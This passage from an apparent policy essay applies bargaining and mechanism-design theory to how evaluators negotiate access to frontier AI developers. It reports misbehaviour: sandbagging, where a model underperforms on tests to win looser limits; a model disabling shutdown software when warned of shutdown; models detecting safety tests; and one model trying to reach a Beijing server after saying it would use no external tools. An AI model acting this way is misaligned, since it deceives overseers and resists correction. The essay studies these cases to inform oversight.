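The theorem assumes the two valuations are unrelated, but in AI they probably are related. The worse an unreported incident is, the more the developer loses by revealing it and the more an evaluator gains by finding it. *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a textbook chapter, cites work by Philip Reny and Preston McAfee on why such relationships matter. In principle, a coordinator could use one side's reported valuation to check the other's, but the evaluator often can't tell what the access is worth until it has looked at the records.

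More participants would help. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites research showing that trade becomes almost fully efficient as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. But frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and few evaluators can work inside them.

The biggest difference may be that evaluators don't usually pay developers for access. Figueroa (2026) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that money plays a central role in most negotiations over several issues at once, such as mergers and labour contracts. METR and a developer bargain over scope, timing and redactions instead. These are poor substitutes for money, because narrowing the scope to ease the developer's burden also makes the evaluation less useful. Real talks may therefore lose more than the 5/32 in the example.

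Signing early could avoid some of the loss. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an older scheme by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that reaches every worthwhile deal without a subsidy, but some participants expect to lose once they know their own valuations. A developer might accept that risk if it agreed in 2026, before it knew what evaluators might find, to give access to models it would train in 2027. The contract would need a penalty for leaving, or the developer would drop out whenever giving access turned out to be against its interests.

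Who owns what at the start also matters. The Ohio State notes show that full efficiency is possible in the uniform example if each side initially owns half of the object. Neither side then knows whether it will buy or sell, so misreporting its value could hurt it either way. By analogy, evaluators and developers might find it easier to agree if a law gave evaluators some access by default and let the two sides bargain over the rest. The analogy is loose because two parties can both have full access to an incident report but can't both own all of the object.

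### When a menu doesn't separate anyone

Evaluators could also offer a menu of terms and infer what kind of company each developer is from its choice. This works only if different kinds of developers prefer different terms.

Suppose an evaluator gives a certificate to developers that grant deep access, but not to those that grant only shallow access. Deep access would do 8 units of harm to a careful developer, because it has valuable training methods to protect. It would do 5 units of harm to a careless one, mostly through embarrassment. A certificate worth 9 units would persuade both to grant deep access, one worth 6 would persuade only the careless developer, and one worth 4 would persuade neither. Any certificate valuable enough to attract the careful developer would also attract the careless one. To attract only the careful developer, the evaluator would have to ask for something that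 harms careless developers more, such as a search of incident records that leaves training methods alone.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) found a similar failure in a model of an AI system. The system observes a number between 0 and 1 and takes an action. Its user wants the action to equal the number, but the system prefers a higher action, and the difference is its *bias*. The user can cap the action, much as an employer might set a spending limit. The system's capability is the highest action it can take. The system can hide its capability by doing badly on a test, but it can't appear more capable than it is.

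If the user knew everything, the best cap would be 1 minus the bias, or the system's capability if that was lower. In one of the paper's examples, more capable systems are more biased:

bias = 0.4 × capability − 0.1

A system with a capability of 0.8 has a bias of 0.22, so its ideal cap is 0.78, while a system with a capability of 1 has a bias of 0.30 and an ideal cap of 0.70. But the stronger system can get the looser cap by deliberately performing like the weaker one on the test. The user therefore can't lower the cap as measured capability rises. The best option is a single cap for every system, which would be about 0.75 if capabilities were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The user could have set this cap without any testing, so Bergemann and colleagues conclude that "elicitation is futile".

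If more capable systems are less biased, the stronger system already gets the looser cap, so it has no reason to underperform, and the user does as well as they would with full information. If moderately capable systems are the most biased, the user can give them a shared cap and give a looser one to the strongest systems, which can prove their capability.

The paper is preliminary and deliberately simple, and assumes, for instance, that the user knows how bias varies with capability. Applying it to companies is an inference, but the same problem could arise if the developers with the most capable models also had the strongest reasons to cut corners. A scheme's designers would want to restrict those developers the most, so those developers would try to look less advanced. A menu with stricter terms for developers that revealed more capability would then do no better than one set of terms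 for everyone.

It isn't clear whether more advanced developers are more or less careful. Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators deeper access than most rivals have, but OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Evaluations could still inform the public even if they didn't improve the terms. Evaluators may also be able to expose some underperformance. One technique, mentioned by Bergemann and colleagues, is to add a small amount of noise to the model, though doing this to a closed model would usually require the developer's help.

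### When the evidence is the trade secret

Many compromises over access depend on reporting a finding without revealing a secret. For example, redaction removes the secret from the report, and a secure enclave releases the score while hiding the weights. Neither method helps when the evidence for a finding is the same information the developer wants to keep secret.

METR's November study of Anthropic is the clearest case so far, because much of the evidence explaining why Anthropic's research was speeding up could have helped a rival do the same. Studies of alignment could run into this problem too. METR recommends examining whether a developer's training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment, and a convincing answer might require describing the training.

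The evaluator could see everything and publish only its verdict, as METR largely did. This protects the secret but requires readers to trust the evaluator. It also doesn't help if the developer won't show the evaluator the secret.

Delaying publication may help if the secret loses value faster than the evidence. Suppose a secret is worth 8 to its developer and publishing the evidence is worth 6 to the public. If the secret's value halves every six months and the evidence's value halves every year, they are worth 2 and 3 after a year, so the developer could agree to publish then. If both halve every six months, publication always harms the developer more than it benefits the public. The excerpts from OpenAI's 2025 contract show why such a delay would be hard to negotiate, since confidentiality expired after two years for everything except trade secrets.

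### Developers with little to lose by refusing

Some developers lose almost nothing by staying out. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31, only nine of which had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have tested more models privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. But China's binding rules mainly govern applications and don't require developers to assess the risks from a model's capabilities.

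American customers haven't penalised developers for staying silent about safety either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models with downloadable weights are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. The committee wants the United States to build an alternative, so it has a reason to stress their popularity. Even so, customers could easily overlook a missing safety report when the price is low.

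In the earlier formulas, membership is worth 0.48 to a developer, and following the rules lowers its payoff by 0.20. If a developer's customers don't care about evaluation, membership may be worth less than 0.20 to it. The developer would then refuse to join even if the scheme had no penalties, and more accurate evaluators wouldn't change its decision.

Governments can restrict such a developer's products without giving it a reason to join. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. A ban encourages a developer to accept evaluation only if a good result could get the ban lifted.

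### Testing without permission

Once a model is public, outsiders can test it whether or not its developer agrees, as METR did with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in 2025.

Evaluators can run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, where the developer can't see the questions, and they can retrain it or study its internals. Few developers of closed models allow these things. Evaluators also don't need a contract that lets the developer redact their findings.

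In April 2026, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro from its downloadable weights on cloud processors (CAISI, 2026). It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check its setup, and it committed to a set of tests in advance. DeepSeek's figures suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

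The difference showed up mainly on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private programming test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 60%. DeepSeek may have trained on material resembling the public tests, or it may have reported only the tests it did well on. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, so committing to the tests in advance made its findings more credible.

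The method also works for dangerous capabilities. In a British and American study in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (reported in Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Outsiders can also test behaviour, though less reliably. In October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the public API, with no funding or special access from DeepSeek. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when told to allow the shutdown, according to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (The Straits Times). Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. Neo Research had reported the same of DeepSeek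 V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 in June, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

Finding out why a model misbehaved is harder still. The Canadian developer Cohere, a potential rival of Alibaba, tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in October. The Indian Express reported that the model tried to send a short test text to a server in Beijing after writing that it would use no external tools. Other researchers suggested an innocent explanation, that Alibaba had trained the model on exercises that routinely saved files to the company's servers. Critics also objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it happened unprompted. Cohere published its raw records, so others could check what the model had done, but only Alibaba's training records could show whether the innocent explanation was right.

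Public models reveal even less about what happens inside a company. Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations in which agents built on Chinese models showed behaviour such as deception or replication. It found no evidence that any agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cautioned in The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme* that incidents like the Hugging Face attack "might not be publicly reported" in China. Tests of a released model can't show whether its developer has had such an incident, how the developer monitors its agents, or what an unreleased model can do. They also come too late to prevent harm at launch.

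Testing without permission can still make refusal less attractive. If outsiders will publish results anyway, a developer that refuses loses the chance to correct mistakes or explain a bad score before publication. In the example with the empty penalty range, lowering the outside option from zero to below −0.17 would create a workable range. But a developer whose worst problems are internal has little to fear from tests of its public model, and if that model does well, the developer gets a credible endorsement without giving evaluators internal access.
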